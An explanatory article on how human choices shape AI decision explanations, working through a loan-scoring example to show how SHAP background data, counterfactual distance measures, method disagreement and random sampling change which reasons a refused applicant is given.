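# How human choices and expectations shape explanations of AI decisions, and whether people understand them

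## What an AI explanation is and where people's choices enter it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. Most of this research concerns decision systems, which are AI systems that either decide something about a person or a case, such as a loan application, or advise someone who decides, such as a doctor reading a scan. The aim predates the term XAI, since MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a significant component for explaining its advice, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recall in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

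Interest in explanations has grown because the models have become harder to understand. A neural network consists of a huge number of numerical weights. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that these raw numbers mean nothing to a person looking at them. Developers therefore add an explanation tool, a method or program that produces a statement or picture of why the system gave an output. The recipient of the explanation may be a refused applicant, a doctor, an auditor or the data scientist who built the model.

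### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as income + 2 × savings, both in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 40 + 2 × 5 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. For example, an approved applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 10 scores 70. The refused applicant scores 20 points less, and an attribution comparing the two would assign 10 of those points to income and 10 to savings. Real tools usually compare the case with many others, called the background data. The widely used tool SHAP divides the difference among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

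A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 euros more in savings. This kind of explanation does not measure how much each input mattered.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture said to have driven the output. It is in effect a feature attribution for pixels, and researchers make similar maps for the words of a text.

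Language models can also explain their answers in words when users ask. Sarkar (2024) objects to calling this text an explanation because it does not accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced the output. Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" instead, because the text comes from outside that process.

Attributions, counterfactuals and heat maps are mostly post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. Martens and colleagues find some irony in using a second complex system to explain the first. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as the bank's formula or a decision tree, a chart of yes/no questions that ends in a decision. But a readable model can easily become unreadable when it is combined with others. For a study of loan explanations, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think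 I Get Your Point, AI!*, trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Nobody can follow all those votes together, even though each tree is readable on its own.

People can misread readable models too. Sokol and Vogt (2024) report in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that drawings of decision trees have misled people into thinking that the top question is the most important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. For example, researchers treated attention, the weight that a language model puts on each word it reads, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

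### From the formula to the letter

The question "why was I refused?" has no single answer, even though the bank's formula is fully transparent. Whoever uses the formula to explain the refusal in a letter to the applicant makes at least six choices.

One choice is which question to answer. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is about the formula, while "Why am I not creditworthy?" is about the applicant's life. Martens and colleagues observe that even experienced data scientists have trouble keeping the two apart. The formula can show only what happened to the score, not whether this person would have repaid. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can answer, and recipients are seldom told its limits.

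The explanation also depends on whom the refused applicant is compared with. Compared with an approved applicant who has the same savings and an income of 50, the refused applicant falls short only on income, but compared with one who has the same income and savings of 10, the shortfall is entirely in savings. Lenders have latitude in choosing the comparison. In the United States, creditors must give refused applicants their principal reasons, and the official commentary gives two sample comparisons, the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark and the average of all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) work through that procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and argue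 for a profile close to the approval line, because it shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying. That seems right for a letter meant to help people improve or correct an application, but a data scientist looking for faults in the model might want a different comparison.

People also choose the explanation method and its settings. The bank could send an attribution or a counterfactual. If it sends an attribution, someone decides which inputs to group together. The Wells Fargo procedure, for example, combines several measures of credit history into a single factor. Even minor settings can change the explanation. Martens and colleagues give the example of running an approximate version of SHAP twice on the same case, changing only the seed of its random number generator, and getting two different sets of important inputs.

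The letter can mention every input if there are only two, but with two hundred, someone has to decide how many reasons to include and which to leave out. An invented letter in the same article shows how much a letter can omit even when every sentence in it is true. It tells a woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan would together have won approval, but it doesn't mention that being a man would have been enough.

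Designers then choose how to word or draw the explanation. "Your savings were too low" and "savings: −10 points" rest on the same calculation, but the first sounds like a verdict and the second like a measurement. Chromik and colleagues showed their attributions as shaded cells in a spreadsheet-like table, which suits readers who are used to spreadsheets. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) say designers should decide who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it before they pick a technique. They add that these decisions are not value-neutral, because they determine whose understanding counts.

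Finally, someone judged the tool good before the bank adopted it, and the test they used was also a choice. Two tests can give opposite results for the explanation "refused because of income". Both compare the refused applicant with an approved applicant who has income 50 and savings 10. The first test changes the refused applicant's income to 50. The score rises to 60 and the refusal disappears, so income mattered and the explanation passes. The second test keeps the original income and changes the savings to 10. The score again rises to 60 and the refusal disappears, so income was not enough to produce the refusal and the explanation fails.

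These are yes/no versions of two standard measures, comprehensiveness (does removing the stated reasons weaken the output?) and sufficiency (do the stated reasons alone sustain it?). Shanklin and colleagues put eight such measures into one mathematical form. The measures differ in how they interpret an explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons they use to check that claim, and how they combine the results. In this account, no single measure is the correct one, because a list of important inputs can be read as different claims, and the right reading depends on what the explanation is used for.

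### What "socio-technical" means

None of the six choices is in the formula. This is the plainest sense in which explanation can be called socio-technical, meaning that it depends on people and their arrangements as well as on technology. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, start from the question "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger need different things from the same self-driving car. They also ask whether the "ability" in "explainability" lies in the model, the reader, or the interaction between them. Much of the field treats it as a property of the model. If it lies partly with the reader, nobody can certify a tool as explainable without saying to whom.

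Ehsan and Riedl's own project illustrates the point. In the second of two rounds, 60 people played *Frogger*, a video game about a frog crossing a road and a river, and said aloud why they made each move. A neural network trained on more than 2,000 of these remarks then produced first-person reasons for the moves of a separate program that played the game. One version of the network had the same narrow view of the board as the playing program, while the other had the whole screen and could cite things the program never took into account. Where the context allowed, participants preferred more detailed reasons, the kind the whole-screen version was built to give. Giving the network the whole screen therefore pleased people, but it made the reasons less faithful to the program's actual decision. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the decision process in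 exchange for speed and natural language.

The social side of explanation also involves people other than the reader. In one imagined scenario, an engineer must decide how much computing capacity a company should rent, and has an AI recommendation with a sound technical explanation. If the choice goes wrong, the engineer answers to colleagues. Knowing that those colleagues had endorsed the recommendation might raise the engineer's confidence more than further technical detail would. The scenario is a proposal for research rather than a result, though the researchers report that in their continuing work an organisation's culture strongly affects whether people act on such advice.

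### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) is the standard reference on what readers expect from an explanation. It surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, from which Miller draws four findings.

People explain an event by contrasting it with an alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the listener expected her to leave it closed. It fails if the listener expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Philosophers call the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated when they ask for an explanation, and an explanation tool that guesses the wrong one answers the wrong question. Contrast also makes explanations shorter, since they only need to mention the differences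 between the two cases.

People also select which causes to mention, and they do so with a bias. Faulty seals are a better explanation for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the oxygen was equally necessary and more certain. Oxygen is present at every launch, and people favour abnormal causes. They also favour recent events and deliberate ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave readers a story about a fatal car crash and asked them to complete an "if only" sentence. More readers changed the driver's route when the story described it as unusual, and more changed the departure time when the driver had left work early.

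People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A student who asks why they got only 50% on an exam wants to know what went wrong, and won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about the same mark. People even prefer a simple cause to a more likely combination of causes. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants tended to attribute a patient's symptoms to one disease rather than several, even when they were given figures that made the combination more probable.

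The last finding is that explaining is a form of conversation, in which people adjust what they say to what they think the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants explaining why a schoolboy had attacked someone gave different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about the boy or about the circumstances of the fight. Someone writing a refusal letter has no conversation partner, so they have to guess what the reader already knows.

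These experiments studied how people explain ordinary events to each other. Applying the findings to AI assumes that people will bring the same habits to a machine, which is reasonable, but the older experiments didn't test this. Some of the philosophy is also disputed, and Miller cites two philosophers who deny that every "why" question has a foil. A more serious worry is that the findings describe what people accept, which can differ from what is true. Miller acknowledges this and notes that if the goal is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better than the real cause, though an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would probably want the real cause.

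Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They borrowed an image from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had written that programmers design for themselves because "the inmates are running the asylum". They surveyed the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on topic, 11 cited no relevant research on how people explain, and of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, only four tested it with data on human behaviour. They called the survey illustrative, and it is too small to support a firm conclusion. Later publications give their argument some support. CERRE found in 2023 that most research still served data scientists who want to improve their models, and Martens and colleagues repeated the asylum line in 2025. The criticism that few researchers test explanations on people is now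 dated, as Sokol and Vogt describe user studies as the current gold standard and worry that the studies contradict one another.

Researchers have good reason to build explanation tools for data scientists, who also receive explanations and need them to find faults. Problems begin when loan applicants get the same tools unchanged.

### Why selection is needed and how it misleads

A full account of a model, such as a printout of all 100 trees in a random forest, is useful to almost no one. Irrelevant details can also distort people's judgments. In experiments that Miller reviews, people predicted a student's grades from weekly hours of study. When they were also given irrelevant facts about the student, their predictions moved toward the middle, apparently because they assumed that everything they were given mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it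 loses information by definition and won't match what the model did for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

Omissions, however, reduce understanding. Todd Kulesza and colleagues, whose work Miller also reviews, gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether their contents were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). People formed the most accurate picture of the system from explanations that were both sound and complete, though these took more effort. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Completeness mattered more than soundness, so a short explanation may be true and still leave people with a poor understanding of the system.

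Selecting reasons is therefore unavoidable, and the woman's loan letter shows why the selection needs to be checked. Recipients cannot tell from the reasons they are given whether any are missing. They would need to know who selected the reasons, by what rule, and how to get the rest.

### What a good explanation is good at

Four different things can make an explanation "good", and studies often report one as if it were another.

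| Property | Meaning | Usual measure | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How well the explanation matches what the system actually did | Change the inputs and see whether the output moves as the explanation implies | Does a higher income remove the refusal? |
| Plausibility | How convincing it seems to people, faithful or not | Ratings by people, or by a language model standing in for them | Does "your savings were too low" sound reasonable? |
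| Tested understanding | What the recipient can answer or predict correctly afterwards | Quiz questions; predictions for new cases | Would 3,000 euros more in savings have been enough? (No: the score would be 56.) |
| Felt understanding | How well recipients say they understand | A rating scale | "I understand why I was refused", from 1 to 5 |

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning whether it shows what the model relied on. People who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights that looked meaningful and would make better decisions, even though none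 of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is indirect. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open validation problem. Plausibility is easier to measure, and it sometimes correlates with faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate explanations on six aspects, such as clarity, and found that higher-rated explanations also tended to be more faithful, in what the paper describes as a limited sample. A convincing explanation therefore still needs separate evidence that it is faithful to the system, but being convincing is no reason to distrust it.

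People can pass a test of understanding from memory. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to passing an exam by memorizing the answers, which does not help with a related but different problem. Asking about new cases, like the 3,000 euros in the table, guards against this. Explanation tools have had mixed results by this stricter standard. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports one study in which saliency maps improved understanding, another in which no technique beat showing people example images, and a third in which many kinds of explanation had no effect, except for the attribution tool LIME on data in tables.

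Ratings of how well people feel they understand an explanation are the easiest measure to collect and remain common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, uses perceived understanding and perceived trust as its outcomes. Some studies also test understanding. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) had 18 computer science students rate each page of a tool on five-point scales and answer three multiple-choice questions about it.

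Both are useful because people's ratings of their own understanding change for reasons unrelated to what they know. Chromik and colleagues showed SHAP explanations of loan risks to 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online, and found that participants' sense of understanding dropped once they had to apply that understanding. Psychologists call this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People can also underrate what they have learned. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same score before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, yet said aloud that they now understood it better. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves against a higher standard.

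## Why one loan refusal can be given different main reasons

Suppose the bank wants to give its refused applicant one main reason. The formula is income + 2 × savings, the pass mark is 60, and the applicant scored 50. Even with a formula this simple, an explanation tool can name either income or savings as the main reason, depending on which other people it compares the applicant with. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a good example. It comes with a proof that only one way of dividing up a score meets certain reasonable requirements, which can make its output look more settled than it is.

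### How SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average score in the background data.

The calculation needs a value for every group of inputs, including the empty group. A group's value is the average score when the inputs in the group keep the applicant's own figures and all the others are "absent". A formula cannot run with blanks, so SHAP fills in the absent inputs with figures from the background data, one background case at a time, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose the background is everyone who applied to the bank, with an average income of 50 and average savings of 8,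 in thousands of euros. The four groups then have these values:

- neither input: 50 + 2 × 8 = 66
- income only: 40 + 2 × 8 = 56
- savings only: 50 + 2 × 5 = 60
- both inputs: 40 + 2 × 5 = 50

SHAP then adds the inputs one at a time and records each change. Adding income first lowers the value from 66 to 56 (−10), and adding savings then lowers it to 50 (−6). In the opposite order, savings lowers it from 66 to 60 (−6) and income lowers it from 60 to 50 (−10). An input's attribution is its average change over all possible orders, so income gets −10 and savings gets −6. These add up to −16, the full difference between 66 and 50.

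The general formula for the attribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in group S, and v is the value of a group. The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The difference on the right is how much i adds to the value of S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2.

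The order makes no difference for the bank's formula because the score is a weighted sum. In Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for such models, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. For savings, that is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6.

The order in which inputs are switched matters when the inputs interact. Suppose the bank gave a 10-point bonus to anyone with both an income of at least 45 and savings of at least 8, and the background is a single approved applicant with 50 and 10, who would now score 80. Switching income to the refused applicant's figure first lowers the score by 20 points, because it also removes the bonus, and switching savings then lowers it by 10. In the other order, switching savings lowers it by 20 and switching income by 10. Averaging the two orders gives each input −15, so they share the lost bonus equally.

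Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out the gap meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the whole gap, absent inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes the values of the groups of inputs as given, and those depend on the background data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that there are many Shapley values despite the uniqueness result.

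### One refusal, three comparisons

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) loosely describes an attribution as the average effect of setting an input to the applicant's value, and raises the question of which distribution to average over. For the refused applicant, three reasonable choices of distribution give three different explanations.

| Background data | Average income | Average savings | Average score | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
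|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 8 | 66 | −10 | −6 |
| Approved applicants | 52 | 16 | 84 | −12 | −22 |
| Applicants of the same age | 30 | 9 | 48 | +10 | −8 |

The applicant and the formula are the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, income is the main reason for the refusal. When the comparison is with approved applicants, the main reason is savings, by a wide margin. When it is with people of the same age, income even counts in the applicant's favour.

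The attributions in the last row add up to +2 because the applicant scored 50, slightly above the average of 48 for people of that age. They explain that difference, but a score of 48 would also have led to a refusal. The pass mark of 60 isn't used in the calculation for any of the rows. SHAP explains the difference from the background, so it explains the difference from approval only if the background consists of approved people.

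Comparing people with others of their own age can still be sensible. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared men aged 62 to 75 first with the general population and then with other older men. A doctor might well prefer the second comparison, to learn what is unusual about a 70-year-old patient apart from age.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) presents the choice of reference point as an advantage because it can frame the "narrative" of the attributions. In a test on house prices, its developers generated background cases to match the cheapest price in the data, and almost every attribution came out positive. For non-technical users, they suggest comparing an applicant with a "perfect candidate", which would presumably make almost every attribution negative.

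### How much the choice matters in credit models

The averages in the loan example were chosen to make the point, so the example can't show how often the main reason changes in practice. A few worked cases with more realistic models suggest that it sometimes changes.

In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model on a public credit dataset and explained its prediction for one person who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important input when they compared this person with all customers or with those who had repaid. When they compared the same person with other defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. The effect attributed to credit use also reversed direction.

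Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar switch between two comparison groups, both made up of people who had narrowly passed. Their simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency was the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use became the largest factor when the
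comparison group had payment histories more like the applicant's and used 27% of their revolving credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley rule does not determine which group to use.

In another case, changing the comparison group changed the lesser reasons but not the main one. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explained why a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club rejected a high-income borrower. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason whether the borrower was compared with all applicants or only with accepted ones. But credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had attributions of about zero in the comparison with all applicants and 0.02 to 0.03 in the comparison with accepted ones, on a predicted default risk of 0.28. Someone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have thought these three inputs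 irrelevant.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as reference data has a negligible effect when both have the same distribution. Two large samples of the same population have nearly the same averages, so the attributions hardly change. This doesn't conflict with these cases, because approved applicants and all applicants are different populations.

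US lenders have to make this choice whenever they select reasons from a credit score. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, allows them to compare the applicant with either people who just passed or all applicants, or to use any other method with substantially similar results. For an additive score like the bank's, either comparison is the same calculation as SHAP. Suppose the people who just passed have an average income of 44 and average savings of 9. The refused applicant then gets −4 for income and −8 for savings, so savings is the main reason, whereas income is the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants.

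When a model has dozens of inputs, the comparison can also determine which reasons appear in the letter, since the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help. It also says that lenders may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but whether a factor counts as one depends partly on the comparison.

### When different methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision, and these can disagree too, because they measure different things. One family of methods uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. In the loan formula, the gradient is 1 for income and 2 for savings, so savings looks more important. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies each rate by the applicant's own figure, which gives 40 for income and 10 for savings, so income looks more important and counts in the applicant's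 favour. The gradient measures how many points another thousand euros would add, Gradient × Input measures how many of the 50 points each input supplied, and SHAP measures how far each input put the applicant above or below the background.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top features differed (21 people), if a feature pushed the prediction in opposite directions (19) or if the top features came in a different order (18). Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales.

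The researchers built six measures of agreement from these answers. Suppose one method lists income (against), savings (against), age (in favour) and debts (against), while another lists income (against), savings (in favour), debts (against) and years in the job (against). *Feature agreement* is the share of reasons that appear on both lists, here three out of four. *Rank agreement* counts only shared reasons in the same position, which are income and savings. *Sign agreement* counts only those with the same direction, which are income and debts. *Signed rank agreement* counts only those with the same position and direction, which leaves income. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a set of features that the user selects.

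Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that agreement varied widely. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case) agreed closely when both rated the same large regions, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The correlation between two gradient methods that rated individual pixels was 0.001.

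Finally, they ran an online survey on how people choose between conflicting explanations. It had 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers), about half of them academics. Each participant saw pairs of explanations for a model's prediction that a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending. Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 33% cited a method's theory or how recent it was, 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP were better for data in tables. Fourteen participants had also seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

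This was a small survey, and habits may have changed since 2022, but the reliance on intuition still seems worrying. People who rely on intuition choose the explanation that seems more plausible, so if a model has learned something strange, they may reject the explanation that reveals it.

### Is each answer correct for its own comparison?

A natural reply is that these explanations don't conflict, because each is correct for its own comparison. Woźnica and colleagues make this argument with the example of a football goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82. His reflexes raise his estimated market value when he is compared with all players or all goalkeepers, but lower it when he is compared with the best goalkeepers. All three statements are true, and the last is the most useful to a goalkeeper who wants to improve.

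The reply seems right about the choice of background data. Comparing an applicant with other people is legitimate, and the income attributions of −10, −12 and +10 all follow correctly from the bank's formula. But the reply only helps applicants who know which comparison was made. If a refusal letter gives income as the main reason but leaves out the comparison, the explanation is incomplete and the applicant has no way to complete it.

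An explanation can also be correct without answering the question people have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes that standard SHAP explains why an output differs from the average output, and that the average may not be an outcome anyone expected, or even a possible one. Suppose the bank approves 45% of applicants and applies SHAP to the decision itself, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The attributions then explain why this applicant got 0 rather than 0.45, even though the only possible decisions are 0 and 1.

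Merrick and Taly therefore want people to state the question before they calculate anything. To explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise calls the usual choice of background "arbitrary" and recommends using cases that are similar to the applicant but received the other decision. Both ideas fit Shanklin and colleagues' argument for using a profile close to the approval line. A fixed rule like this would also make it harder for a lender to pick the most convenient comparison.

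Even when the comparison group is well chosen, SHAP can hide a feature's effect because it averages over the group's members. If half of the approved applicants earned 20 and half earned 60, someone earning 40 would get an attribution of zero for income. Income made a difference of 20 points in every comparison, but the positive and negative differences cancel out. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution but was the largest factor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

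The reply is weaker when the method of filling in absent inputs changes. Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills them in with values from background cases that match the person on the inputs already present. Merrick and Taly tried this on an invented hiring model that accepts every man, rejects every woman and ignores lifting ability. In their data, all the good lifters were men. For a man who lifts well, the method gave sex and lifting ability equal attributions of 0.05. When they filled in the absent inputs without matching, sex got 0.10 and lifting ability got nothing. The equal split might be defensible as a statement about what an observer who doesn't know the person's sex could infer from lifting ability, but it is false as a reason for the decision.

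### Running the same explanation twice

Random sampling causes a different kind of variation, which the reply does not cover. An exact calculation needs a value for every group of inputs, averaged over all the background cases, and 16 inputs form 65,536 groups. Tools therefore often use a sample of background cases, commonly 100, and may try only some of the groups. Two runs can then give different attributions even though both are meant to make the same comparison.

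In the loan example, suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 20, savings have one of 10, and the two are unrelated. The bank draws 100 of its applicants at random as the background. Income should be the main reason, at −10 against −6 for savings, but the sample averages will differ slightly from those of all applicants, and savings would come first in about 8% of samples. With samples of 1,600, this would almost never happen.

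Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the problem on four datasets. By "explanation multiplicity" they mean that repeated runs of one method give substantially different explanations of the same case. For this part of the study, they explained each case five times with the same trained model but different random backgrounds of 100, then compared every pair of runs. The table shows the results for a neural network designed for tabular data.

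| Dataset | People | Inputs | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed at least once in the five runs for 67.7% of people.

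One extreme example is an applicant in the German Credit data whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. One run gave the top three reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another gave savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. Over the five runs, credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same data, however, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

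A common measure of stability, the ℓ2 distance between two explanations, would have missed nearly all of this. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their attributions. Suppose one run gives income −10.2 and savings −10.0, and the next gives −9.9 and −10.1. The distance is only about 0.3, but the main reason has changed. If the attributions instead go from −10 and −6 to −14 and −8, the distance is about 4.5, but the main reason is the same. Hwang and colleagues used randomly generated explanations to set thresholds for substantial disagreement. By ℓ2 distance, the share of pairs over the threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, including the one where the top three reasons changed in half of the pairs. A measure based on rankings is the relevant one because the ranking is what someone sees in a refusal letter.

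Each random sample of 100 people stands in for a larger population, so when two runs give different main reasons for the same comparison with that population, at least one of them is wrong about it. Each run is still formally correct for its own sample, at least where the tool tries every group of inputs, but applicants don't want to know how they compare with 100 randomly chosen people. Merrick and Taly had already calculated confidence intervals for this in 2019. In their bicycle model, the 95% interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 background cases, so even the sign was uncertain, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

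Larger background samples reduce these differences but don't always eliminate them. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks under most sampling methods, even when the background was the entire training set. Background sampling cannot explain those remaining differences. The tool still tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 groups, and the researchers could not fully control the randomness in that step.

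Another option is to replace the random sample with a fixed summary of the data, such as 100 typical cases found by a clustering method called k-means. This made the runs agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78–90% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed substantially from the one calculated with the full training data. The summary had changed the comparison, so the explanations were more consistent but measured something slightly different. Fixing the random seed would be worse still, because it would only reproduce the result of one arbitrary sample.

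Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting which reasons appear consistently. In their study, one run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, a bank could run the explanation five times for one refusal letter in under a minute.

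## How a tool decides what a rejected applicant should change

A counterfactual explanation measures how far an applicant is from the pass mark for approval, whereas a feature attribution compares the applicant with other people. The refused applicant is 10 points short. Another 10,000 euros of income would close the gap, as would another 5,000 in savings, 4,000 of income plus 3,000 in savings, or many other combinations. Because a full list would be too long to be useful, the tool has to pick one or two. Most tools pick the smallest change, so someone has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in savings.

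### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the method on which much of the later work builds. Their ideal counterfactual alters the applicant's data as little as possible while producing the result the applicant wanted. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still gives the "closest" alternative with a different outcome as the definition in use. The tool finds it by solving:

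min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data and x′ is an altered version of it. The model gives x′ a score of f(x′), and y′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 60 in the loan example. The first part of the formula is a penalty for missing that target, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The second part, d, is the distance between the real data and the altered data. The search adjusts the altered data while the model's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training.

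To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread among the people in the data, then adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which for income is the median of everyone's distance from the median income. Some scaling like this is necessary because euros and years in a job can't be added together directly. Suppose the spread is €20,000 for income and €2,000 for savings.

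| How the designer measures the change | Income +10 | Savings +5 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | 10 | 5 | Save more |
| Divided by typical spread | 0.5 | 2.5 | Earn more |
| Divided by spread, with income marked as unchangeable | Not allowed | 2.5 | Save more |

Incomes vary much more than savings in this example, so another 10,000 euros of income counts as a smaller step than another 5,000 euros of savings. If savings at another bank had a spread of 10,000 euros, the two changes would tie at 0.5, even with the same formula and applicant. So the other applicants still affect the explanation, because the spread of their incomes and savings sets the scale.

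At λ = 0.01, the tool would stop at an income of 47,500 euros and a score of 57.5, because going further would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty. The applicant would still be refused at that point, so the tool raises λ and searches again. At λ = 1, it stops only 25 euros short of the 50,000 needed, and it keeps raising λ until the result is close enough.

Adding up the changes in this way also keeps the advice short. Each extra point adds 0.05 units of distance if it comes from income and 0.25 if it comes from savings, so the tool changes only income. A distance that squares each change before adding would split the change between the two. If that distance were measured in plain euros, the tool would recommend 2,000 more in income and 4,000 more in savings.

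Wachter and colleagues showed that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible suggestions. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the suggested changes for this student included a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages have a small range, so a drop of about five points counted as a small change compared with changes in exam scores. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

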